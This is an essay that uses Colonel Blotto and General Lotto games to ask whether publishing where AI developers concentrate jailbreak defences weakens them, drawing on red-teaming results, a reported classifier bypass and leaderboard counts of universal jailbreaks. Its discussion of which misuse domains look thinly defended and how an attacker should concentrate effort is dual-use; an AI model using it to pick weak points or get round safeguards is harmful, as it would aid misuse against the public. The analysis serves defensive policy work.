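# Does publishing where jailbreak defences are concentrated weaken them? An analysis with Colonel Blotto games

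## The disclosure decision and the game used to analyse it

Companies that build large AI models try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. A developer has limited staff and computing power, and it can refuse only so many harmless requests before it annoys too many honest customers. It divides these limited resources unevenly, so it protects heavily against some kinds of misuse and very little against others. It must then choose how much of this pattern to make public. Customers, regulators and independent researchers have good reasons to want to know where the protection is, but so do the people it is meant to stop.

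Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a model close to this situation. In the Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921, two players divide fixed budgets over several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. If the players are the developer and the attacker, and each kind of misuse is a battlefield, one can calculate how much worse the developer does when the attacker has seen the developer's plan.

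### Jailbreaks and the safeguards against them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant to block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model and says they vary greatly in how much they unlock. Some unlock only minor misbehaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

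Developers combine several safeguards, or measures against misuse. Anthropic names four layers for its Claude Fable 5 model. The first is safety training, in which the developer trains the model before release to refuse harmful requests. The second is classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful, so they can stop requests the model would have complied with. The third is access controls, which limit who may use which abilities and matter most where legitimate and criminal work look alike. For example, a security tester hired by a company to break into its own network needs much the same help as a criminal. Anthropic expects to block most such work until it can better restrict it to people it can trust. The fourth is offline monitoring, which reviews records of past use. This happens too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can reveal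 a pattern and give the developer grounds to close an account.

Defending against jailbreaks takes limited resources. Specialists have to decide what counts as dangerous in their field, and classifiers use computing power on every request they read. The tightest limit may be the number of harmless requests a developer is willing to block by mistake. Anthropic gives its cyber classifiers what it calls a "safety margin", which means they block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some harmless ones. A wider margin stops more misuse but also turns away more honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, in effect accepting more inconvenience to its customers to strengthen its defences in one domain. A domain is a kind of misuse that a developer can defend against separately, and an allocation is how the developer divides its defensive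 effort among domains.

The game simplifies that effort into a single budget. In practice, a developer cannot, for example, use an hour of a virologist's time to reduce false alarms in cybersecurity. But each resource is limited, and using more of it in one domain usually leaves less for another.

### What a disclosure gives away

A published description of safeguards can reveal coverage (which domains have a defence at all), strength (how hard each defence would be to get through), mechanism (how a defence works, such as what a classifier looks for), and known weaknesses (such as a jailbreak that still succeeds). A developer can publish any one of these and hold back the rest. Anthropic's list of the cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block reveals nearly all coverage information, with a little about strength in the remark on the wider margin. A developer that reported only how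 many hours its hired testers had spent without success would reveal strength but nothing about mechanism.

The subject here is the allocation, which consists of coverage and strength. Mechanism and known weaknesses belong to an older debate in computer security about whether to publish a system's design and flaws. On flaws, Anthropic agrees with the long-standing view among security professionals that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. It acknowledges that attackers sometimes build working attacks from public reports and patches.

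That view does not carry straight over to allocations, because announcing a thinly defended domain does not lead to a repair in the way that announcing a software flaw does. A software flaw is a mistake, and once the vendor has issued a repair and users have installed it, the report is of little use to an attacker. The developer may have left a domain thinly defended on purpose, having judged other domains more dangerous and put the money there. With a fixed budget, it can strengthen that domain only by weakening another.

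Most of the case for secrecy is that a published map of the defences saves attackers time and shows them the gaps. Without a map, someone who has a month to spend on misusing a model must use part of it finding out where the defences are. Paarporn and Marden (2026) make the general point in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey of Blotto games for engineers, that any adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it. The map most helps an attacker who has little preference about which harm to cause. An attacker set on one particular harm learns only whether that harm is heavily defended.

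But a developer might want to advertise that attackers will have a hard time, because a published strength may turn them away, as an alarm box on the front of a house may turn away a burglar. *When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) describes how this could work in business. A firm announces how much it will invest in a new market, and its rival must then either match the sum or stay out. The paper also considers two companies that guard their data servers against the same hacker, and whether one of them could relieve the pressure on itself by publicly committing security to some of its servers.

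Disclosure also helps outside researchers, who can test a developer's claim of coverage only if they know about it, and who may find a gap before an attacker does. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review, and such an invitation is hard to issue without saying what counts. A researcher may also correctly object that a whole domain deserves more defence than it gets. In that case the thin defence was a mistake, and disclosure led to its repair.

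Both lines of thought are sound as far as they go. They give no sizes, though, and the decision depends on sizes.

### Borel's game

Young (1978), in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, reports that Borel framed his example as a problem of defence, with three points to hold against an aggressor who has equal forces. In a small version, the defender and the attacker each have six units of force, and the three points are of equal value. Both sides divide their forces at the same time, without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more units to a point takes it, and a tie splits its value.

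Suppose the defender puts two units on each of three points and the attacker, who also has six units, finds out. The attacker abandons one point, sends three units to each of the others and takes both. Concentrating the defence does not help, because if the defender puts four units on the first point and one on each of the others, the attacker can leave the first alone and take the other two. Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, give the general recipe, which is to concede one defended point and use the force saved to slightly outnumber the defender everywhere else. With three points and equal forces, this always wins two points, but winning all three would take more than six units.

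The attacker's plan is just as vulnerable as the defender's. If the defender learned that the attacker was sending no units to the first point and three to each of the others, it could reply with one, five and zero, and hold two points. No pair of fixed plans is stable, because each side can win two of the three points against any fixed plan by the other, and both sides cannot hold two at once.

A player can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which is a rule for choosing at random among allocations with stated probabilities. A draw is the allocation that the rule produces on one occasion. A fixed plan is called a pure strategy. *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces* (Jayanti, 2021) defines an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain on average by changing alone.

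In *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, Weinstein states the well-known condition for equilibrium with three equal points and equal forces. A mixed strategy is an equilibrium strategy if the amount sent to each point is equally likely to be anything from zero to two thirds of the total force. If the defender has six units, each point gets between zero and four. One attacking unit sent to a point then beats the defender there a quarter of the time, two units win half the time, and four always win. Each unit therefore adds a quarter of a point to the attacker's average winnings, but units beyond four on the same point add nothing. However the attacker divides six units, they win at most one and a half points on average, which is half the total value. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the rule and all the odds, so long as the allocation drawn stays secret.

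Producing such draws is harder than it sounds, because the three random amounts must add up to exactly six every time. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, describe a geometric method:

1. Draw a triangle with three equal sides, one for each point to defend, and draw the largest circle that fits inside it.
2. Raise a hemisphere over the circle, like a dome, and pick a spot on its surface at random, with equal areas equally likely.
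3. Drop straight down from that spot to the triangle and measure the distance to each of the three sides.
4. Divide the forces in proportion to those distances.

In a triangle of this kind, the three distances always add up to the height, so each allocation uses exactly the whole budget. Because of a property of the sphere, each distance is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the circle's diameter, which is two thirds of the triangle's height.

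Progress on the game was slow. According to Boix-Adserà and colleagues, Borel's 1921 paper was the first in game theory to describe pure and mixed strategies, but it contained no general solution. Jayanti writes that Borel and Jean Ville solved the case of three equal battlefields 17 years later, in 1938. (Paarporn and Marden credit the 1921 paper with that solution, but the later date has better support.) The colonel first appeared in 1950, when Gross and Wagner, writing for the US Air Force's Project RAND, described him and an enemy fighting over hills of different value. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also mention a sizable classified American military literature from the post-war years.

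In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal forces and any number of equally valuable battlefields. A developer and its attackers also have unequal forces, but some of the domains they contest matter far more than others, and for that combination the original game has exact solutions only in special cases. Analysts usually use the General Lotto game instead, which requires each side to stay within its budget only on average and is much easier to solve.

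### What "weakens" means

Gross and Wagner formulated the Blotto game as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both sides than another. In the six-unit case, every point the attacker takes is one the defender loses.

The zero-sum form makes the game solvable but limits what it can represent. With only two players, the game leaves out the researcher who reads a safeguard description and reports a gap, and the customer who trusts a product more because of the description. Any such benefit has to be weighed separately. The game also leaves little room for deterrence. Attackers gain nothing from unspent force, so an attacker who gives up on one battlefield has every reason to turn to another rather than stop attacking.

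Within these limits, publication weakens a defence when it raises the expected loss, which is the share of total value that the attacker wins on average, from 0 to 1. Bad publicity or a burst of failed attempts after an announcement would not count as weakening.

In the six-unit case, a defender who randomises well and keeps the resulting allocation secret has an expected loss of one half. If the attacker sees the allocation before moving, the expected loss rises to two thirds, so disclosure increases the expected loss by one sixth of everything at stake. This figure assumes that the attacker sees the complete, exact allocation, is as strong as the defender, and can strike anywhere. A list of covered domains would reveal much less than the complete allocation.

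## What is already public about where defences are concentrated

The six-unit example compared an attacker who sees the whole allocation with one who sees none of it. Real attackers fall between the two, because developers already publish a good deal about their safeguards and outside testers publish more. How much further disclosure weakens the defences depends on what attackers could already read.

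### Anthropic's list of cyber uses

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of what Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. It sorts computer security requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them. For now, the classifiers should also block high-risk dual uses, which include hired security testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Anthropic expects to allow many requests for low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly reachable systems, but still blocks a large fraction. Benign uses, such as installing patches or analysing logs, should pass unless a classifier makes a mistake.

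Anthropic also names activities that the cyber classifiers don't cover, including fraud and scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, automated scraping of websites, and general financial crime such as stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic considers others harmless, but it doesn't say which are which. A scammer can learn from the list that the cyber classifiers don't cover scams without malware, but not whether another classifier does.

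The list gives fine detail about what Anthropic intends the classifiers to do, which may differ from what they do in practice. The list also depends on other companies' products, because Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find only those software flaws that other widely available models can also find. As those models improve, some requests should move from blocked to permitted.

On the strength of its defences, Anthropic doesn't say how large the wider safety margin is or exactly where a classifier's threshold is. It describes the mechanism in another document, its *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model. In the first stage, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate model that helps decide whether to block the conversation.

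### The June 2026 bypass

Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas where classifiers would intervene: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The system card added a fourth, the development of frontier AI models (the most capable ones). When one of these classifiers fires, a weaker model normally answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

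Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

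Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier against the reported behaviour. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier succeeds against that technique over 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The detailed list of cyber uses appeared only after that.

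So the list cannot have helped the researchers. The launch documents had already named cybersecurity as a covered domain, but it is hard to see how that helped them. The Amazon team got through in a domain that Anthropic had just announced it was defending heavily, whereas the fear about publishing an allocation is that attackers will go where the defence is thin. The researchers would also have learned of the coverage from the first notice they received. Anthropic does not explain in either of its accounts how they arrived at their method, so some published detail about how the defences work may have helped, but nothing suggests that knowing the coverage did.

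The bypass also seems to have been minor. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique got past the classifiers only within their safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

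The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about how much disclosure weakens defences. It is a better example of a developer publicly shifting its effort. Anthropic increased protection in one domain, which meant blocking some harmless requests, and it announced both effects.

A different dispute revealed more about which areas are thinly defended. When a researcher posted what looked like a jailbreak of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post showed only a way past the model's own refusals. The spokesperson said that independent classifiers enforce the strongest protections against the most dangerous risks, and the company gave bioweapons and sophisticated cyberattacks as examples of high-risk activities. Anthropic also described the weakness of refusals as a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models. An attacker can infer that any domain without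 a classifier is protected mainly by refusals, which have a known weakness.

### How the emphasis has moved since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, a tier of precautions in the company's own policy. It aimed them narrowly at misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) traces Anthropic's present layers of defence back to the classifiers the company deployed with Claude Opus 4 that month. OpenAI also outlined stronger safeguards and further testing for biology in June 2025, as its models approached a danger threshold in that domain.

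Cybersecurity joined biology as a focus of defences in 2026. In February, OpenAI released the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the month before it launched Fable 5. It also dropped the narrow approach to biology and sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model.

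That broad block lasted about two months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced that a retrained classifier had cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Attackers could learn from the announcement where the new boundary lay, because it listed virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects still blocked. The defence did not necessarily get weaker. Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that better separates harmless questions from dangerous ones, and says it checked that the new version still generally catches the dangerous ones.

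The same two domains have stayed at the top since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, again describes extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. So does Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November. Mythos is the same model as Fable under a different access policy, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for it through separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. These programmes also reveal that both domains are defended, since organisations would otherwise not need special access.

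For a year and a half, anyone could have followed the broad outline of both companies' allocations from press announcements alone. The two outlines are very similar. Timm and colleagues note that developers in general have spent the most effort on bioweapons and offensive cybersecurity. An attacker could therefore make a fair guess at where a developer's defences are concentrated, even if that developer published nothing.

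### Test results in developers' own documents

Developers also publish the results of red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These results give information about how strong the defences are, and for Fable 5 almost all of that information is about cyber safeguards. The system card has a chapter on how well these safeguards resist jailbreaks, but no equivalent for the chemical and biological safeguards. Its chapter on chemical and biological risk covers what the model can do.

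The cyber chapter gives many figures on how well the defences hold. By 5 June, a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. The attempts produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. A private competition drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker on short cyber tasks. The attacker completed 73% of them on Claude Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. The company also gives a target time, expecting the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts.

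Anthropic points out weaknesses in this evidence. Participants spent the 1,000 hours attacking a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. They could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. A determined criminal might do both, so the hours are better read as a rough sign of difficulty than as a measure of how long a jailbreak would take.

The card gives little basis for comparison with other domains. It reports that Fable 5, used without Anthropic's standard instructions, responded harmlessly to 96.94% of plainly harmful requests across 16 policy areas. It doesn't break that figure down by area, so the average could hide a very uneven defence. Anthropic does break down its tests of longer conversations by area, but it warns against comparing the scores because some areas have harder marking schemes.

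The scope of a bug bounty also indicates where defences are concentrated. The competition described in the card covers cyber tasks, and the HackerOne programme that Anthropic opened after the June episode accepts cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 to rank submissions, with each step several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak scores higher the further it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, the more tasks it works on, and the easier it is to find and use. Honest researchers can use the scale to decide what to look for, but anyone else can also use it to see which outcomes Anthropic most fears.

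OpenAI publishes less detail. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes further rounds of internal and external testing but does not give hours by domain. Both documents say that the model refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher-risk, but they do not explain how OpenAI makes that judgement. This complicates the idea of a single allocation, because two attackers who have read the same page may face different defences, and neither can tell from the page which defences apply.

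### What outside testers measure

An attacker choosing between domains would benefit most from knowing how much effort it takes to break each one on the same model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published something close to this. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours to find, 30 times as long as the 10 minutes needed for other harmful content. He also reported that general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance, and he credited the gains in safety to investment in engineering. This fits the game's assumption that developers build defences with limited resources and can choose where to put them.

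Such numbers go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a biological-misuse jailbreak between two models released six months apart. An attacker relying on the measurement of the older model would have badly underestimated the time needed to jailbreak the newer one. The Institute had nonetheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

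In the system card, Anthropic published more recent figures from the Institute on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Testers needed a few hours to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days they sometimes got the model through several steps of a longer attack, but could not reliably get it to complete one. The Institute cautions that these were interim results from a compressed test in an unfamiliar setting, and that the times are not comparable with its results for other safeguards. These figures therefore do not update the 30-to-1 ratio.

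FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, has produced the fullest public comparison. In July 2026 its researchers (Timm and colleagues) tested current models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. They made 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The team tried every candidate on eight harmful requests per domain, then tried the more successful ones on 24 others, and finally tried those that passed on the full set of 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a single domain, a narrower definition than Anthropic's.

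| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Some of the variation is between domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the results, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. This can be lower than the overall $58 because the overall figure counts a jailbreak only once even if it works in several domains. The announcement also overstates the result by describing the $58 attack as working in every domain tested. The technical report requires success in only one domain, and the expert candidates included no universal biological jailbreak of Grok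 4.5, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more. This looks like a developer strengthening its biology defences and leaving the rest unchanged, and an outsider could see it without any disclosure by the developer.

Part of that contrast may come from errors in the automated system that judged which answers were harmful. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human judges, it missed 33% of the successful biological jailbreak attempts but only 11.4% of the cyber ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would register on about two thirds of them, short of the 75% needed to count. The ten successes against Grok 4.3 show that the misses were not always spread evenly. The researchers argue that these errors don't change the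 ranking of models, which seems right because the error rates of the two weaker models were similar. The argument doesn't extend to the ranking of domains, and defences in biology probably look somewhat stronger in these results than they are.

The dollar figures are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI did not test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can work better against strong defences, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. It withheld operational details from the public version and gave the developers a fuller version.

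The leaderboard reveals almost nothing about how defences are allocated in the two best-defended models. A zero in all five domains could mean that the developer has defended them equally, or that one domain is defended just well enough to pass the test and another far better than it needs to be. Measurements of this kind therefore reveal the allocation of weak defences but not of strong ones.

### What an attacker still cannot read

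The main sources differ in which of the four kinds of information they give away.

| Source | Coverage | Strength | Mechanism | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, list of cyber uses | Detailed, with exclusions | Margin wider than before, size not given | Classifiers described in outline | None specific |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 system card | Four areas | Hours and success rates, mainly for cyber | Two-stage screening | Partial jailbreaks, described by outcome |
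| Anthropic, biology update | Subjects still blocked | None | Classifier retrained on revised rules | Some harmless requests still blocked |
| OpenAI, *Path to Astra* | Cyber | One refusal rate | Layers named | None specific |
| UK AI Security Institute, trends report | Biological misuse singled out | Change in expert time | None | Universal jailbreaks in every system tested |
| Timm and colleagues | Five domains tested | Counts and costs | General recommendations | Which models fail, with details withheld |

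Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly announced the main domains their defences cover, so they can no longer keep this secret. A notice on a blocked request would reveal much of it anyway. A developer that withheld the names of its main covered domains now would give up the benefits of publication and hide very little.

Less is public about how strong the defences are. An attacker choosing between biology and cyber on Fable 5 has a figure of about 1,000 hours of failed attempts for one domain but no comparable figure for the other. Developers have not published the exact position of each classifier's boundary or how they divide staff and computing power among domains. Refusal rates and hours of testing give some idea of strength, but each developer measures them in its own way and mostly in the domain where it considers its defences best.

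The domains that nobody advertises are harder to classify. Anthropic's list mentions fraud and financial crime only as exclusions from the cyber classifiers, and FAR.AI did not test either domain. Timm and colleagues suggest that safeguards which fail in the most heavily defended areas are likely to fail elsewhere too, and the Institute's 10-minute figure for other harmful content is consistent with this. An attacker with no strong preference among harms therefore already has good reason to try these domains first. A published allocation would also show which of them is weakest, and by how much.

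## The best secret allocation

Measuring the value of that information requires a baseline, which is how much a developer loses when attackers know its general situation but not its current allocation. The baseline was one half in the six-unit example, where the two sides had equal forces and fought over equally valuable points. For unequal budgets and domains of unequal value, we can calculate it using the General Lotto game.

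### Why the budgets bind only on average

The strict budget makes the Blotto game hard to solve. Gross and Wagner solved it in three cases: two battlefields with any values and any forces, three battlefields of different values with equal forces, and any number of equally valuable battlefields with equal forces. Roberson's 2006 solution still required all battlefields to have equal values.

Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games*, introduced the General Lotto game and solved it for whole numbers of units. Players only have to keep to their budgets on average, so a player with 100 units may use 150 on one occasion and 50 on the next. Because the amounts in different domains no longer have to add up to the budget each time, each domain can be solved separately. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, a working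 paper published in a journal in 2021, solved the game for continuous amounts, any budgets and any values, even when the two players disagree about the values. For the simpler case where the players agree, Kovenock and Roberson credit closely related results to several earlier papers, the oldest from 1980.

An average budget is a more realistic assumption for attackers than for a developer. "The attacker" in the game stands for everyone who tries to misuse a model. Most of them spend an idle evening on it and a few have a funded team, so any figure for their resources is already an average. A developer, however, can't double its staff for a month whenever a random number comes out high.

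### An invented example

Suppose a developer defends four domains. Biological misuse accounts for 0.5 of the total value at stake, cyber for 0.3, chemical for 0.15 and fraud for 0.05. The defender has 100 units of effort and the attacker has 40, measured so that one unit of attack offsets one unit of defence. All these numbers are invented, and they describe no real company. Ties go to the defender, because nobody loses a domain that nobody attacks. (Kovenock and Roberson find that the tie rule doesn't affect their results for the Lotto game.)

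In equilibrium, the defender picks the level for each domain at random, with every amount from zero to a maximum equally likely. The maximum is twice the defender's budget multiplied by the domain's value, so it is 100 units for biology and 10 for fraud. The attacker leaves each domain alone with probability 0.6 and otherwise draws an amount from the same range as the defender.

| Domain | Value | Defender's range | Defender's average | Attacker's average | Average loss |
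|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.50 | 0–100 | 50 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Cyber | 0.30 | 0–60 | 30 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Chemical | 0.15 | 0–30 | 15 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Fraud | 0.05 | 0–10 | 5 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 100 | 40 | 0.20 |

The attacker ignores biology most of the time, but when it does attack biology it uses 50 units on average, more than its average total budget of 40. It concentrates its units this way because it can't match the defender's 100 units in every domain. If it always spread its units thinly over all four domains, it would gain nothing and the defender could respond easily.

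The attacker contests each domain 40% of the time. When it does, both sides draw from the same range, so each wins half the time. The attacker therefore takes each domain with probability 0.2, and the expected loss is 0.20.

### Why neither side can do better

The attacker might hope to beat 0.20 by choosing its targets more cleverly. To see that it can't, work out what one unit of attack wins in each domain:

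1. The biological level is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so each attacking unit adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. Biology is worth 0.5, so the unit adds 0.005 to the attacker's expected winnings.
2. In fraud, a unit adds ten percentage points, but the domain is worth only 0.05. The unit again adds 0.005.
3. Cyber and chemical give the same figure (0.3 divided by 60, and 0.15 divided by 30).
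4. Units above a domain's ceiling add nothing, because the attacker has already won there.

Each unit of attack wins at most 0.005, wherever the attacker uses it. An attacker that spends an average of 40 units therefore wins at most 0.20.

The same argument limits the defender. The attacker leaves each domain alone 60% of the time, so the defender keeps 0.60 of the total value on average even with no defence. A unit of defence in biology matters only in the other 40% of cases, where it adds one percentage point to the chance of holding the domain. Biology is worth 0.5 of the total value, so each unit there adds 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.002. A unit in any of the other three domains adds the same amount. With 100 units the defender can add at most 0.20 to the 0.60, so it keeps at most 0.80 and loses at least 0.20.

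The defender's rule guarantees a loss of at most 0.20, and the attacker's rule guarantees a loss of at least 0.20, so the two rules form an equilibrium.

The same steps give the general formula. If the defender has X units and the attacker has Y, and Y is no larger than X, the expected loss is Y/(2X). If Y is larger than X, the defender, rather than the attacker, must leave domains empty some of the time, and the expected loss is 1 − X/(2Y). For example, a defender with 100 units facing 150 units of attack gives each domain nothing a third of the time, and the expected loss is 0.67. When the budgets are equal, both formulas give one half, as in the six-unit example.

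In these formulas, the defender's loss depends only on the ratio of the budgets, not on the number of domains or their individual values. The individual values do affect where the effort goes.

Kovenock and Roberson explain the solution by comparing each domain to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Because budgets are limited, a unit bid in one domain is unavailable elsewhere, which gives each unit an implicit value. In the example above, that value is 0.005 for the attacker and 0.002 for the defender, so one more unit would help the attacker two and a half times as much as it would help the defender.

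### How much the average budget matters

If the attacker can never use more than 40 units, the defender can get its loss below 0.20. It can always put 40 units on biology, where the attacker then can never win, and randomise the other 60 over the remaining domains. Those domains hold half the total value, and the formula gives a loss of 40/120 of that half, or 0.17.

Kovenock and Roberson show that, with n equally valuable domains, the weaker side does worse under Blotto's strict budgets than in Lotto once its budget falls below 2/n of the stronger side's. With four domains that threshold is one half, and the attacker's budget here is 0.4 of the developer's. They also give a condition under which a Lotto solution carries over to Blotto, but at this budget ratio it requires at least five domains of each value. The figure of 0.20 is therefore cautious, because it allows for an occasional attacker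 with 90 units. A developer that could rule out such attackers would face less risk.

The defender's own budget causes less trouble than one might expect. In this example it can follow the Lotto rule and spend exactly 100 units every time:

1. Pick a number between 0 and 100 at random and give biology that many units.
2. Split what is left among cyber, chemical and fraud in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.

If the number is 70, biology gets 70 units, cyber 18, chemical 9 and fraud 3. Each level is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, so the guarantee of 0.20 still holds. This method works only if biology is worth exactly half the total. If it were worth more, its ceiling would exceed the whole budget.

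The drawback is that anyone who discovered the level in biology could calculate the other three. Independent draws would prevent this and are consistent with the equilibrium, but the total could then be anywhere from 0 to 200 units.

### What randomising buys

Under the equilibrium rule, every domain offers the attacker the same return per unit. Fraud has the weakest defence on average and biology the strongest, but fraud is easier to attack only in proportion to its lower value. A defender who fixed the levels at their averages of 50, 30, 15 and 5 would use the same amounts over time, but an attacker who learned those levels would know exactly how many units each domain requires and would never waste any.

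As in the six-unit example, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the odds. A developer could announce that biology gets half of its effort on average and fraud a twentieth, and the expected loss would stay at 0.20 as long as the current draw stayed secret. So in this model, a developer has no reason to hide its general priorities, but has some reason to hide how strong each defence is this month.

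The guarantee also does not depend on what the attacker wants. The 0.20 measures losses by the defender's own values, and the limit of 0.005 per unit applies whatever the attacker's motive. This is useful because the theory gets much messier when the two sides value domains differently. Kovenock and Roberson give an example with equal budgets and five different equilibria, in which one player's winnings range from 0.54 to 0.93 of the total value it assigns to the domains. A developer could not tell in advance which equilibrium would occur, but it could still rely on the guarantee.

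### What a random draw could mean for a developer

Troops can move from hill to hill overnight. Safeguards are slower, and some are better suited to random draws than others.

Review of past conversations is probably the best fit for a secret allocation. A developer whose specialists can read only a small share of flagged conversations could randomly redraw each domain's share every week. Users would notice nothing, the cost would be small, and an attacker would struggle to find out the current share. But review happens after the model has given the harmful answer, so this randomises the attacker's chance of being caught without changing the chance that the jailbreak succeeds.

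Classifier thresholds are also easy to change, and they act before harm occurs, but users would notice the changes. If the threshold for biology moved at random, a student's question about viruses might go through on Monday and fail on Thursday, and the developer could give no explanation except chance. Attackers could also measure the threshold in an afternoon by sending requests, so the random draw wouldn't stay secret for long.

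A random draw before each release could decide how many hours red-teamers spend on each domain. The draw would be harder to observe here, and a domain given few hours would stay weak for months, until the next release.

It is unclear whether any developer does any of this. The changes Anthropic announced in 2026, such as the wider safety margin for cyber and the narrower block on biology questions, were deliberate, not random.

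A developer has an obvious reason to refuse the equilibrium rule, which gives biology fewer than 10 of the 100 units one time in ten. The rule is optimal on average, but no developer would want to tell a regulator that a random draw had left it with almost no defence against biological weapons. A compromise is to guarantee each domain half its average level and randomise above that, so that biology always gets between 25 and 75 units. The attacker then does better by saving its effort and occasionally bringing just over 75 units, enough to win biology for certain. Each unit used this way wins 0.0067 instead of 0.005, and the expected loss rises to 0.27. A developer might well accept the higher expected loss, particularly if it cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average.

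### Estimating the inputs, and what errors cost

The values should measure the extra harm that the model's help would cause. For each domain, a developer could estimate how many people would try, how often the model's help would make the difference, and how much damage would follow, then multiply the three and divide the product by the sum of the products for all domains. Many people would try fraud and the damage would be small, whereas for biology few would try, the damage would be large, and all three numbers are guesses.

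A developer can also use its defences to work out how much value it implicitly places on each area, because average defence is proportional to value in equilibrium. If testing time is a fair measure of defence, the UK AI Security Institute's 30-to-1 ratio means that the developer of the tested model was acting as though biological misuse mattered 30 times as much as other harmful content. The developer's staff could then consider whether they agree with that ratio.

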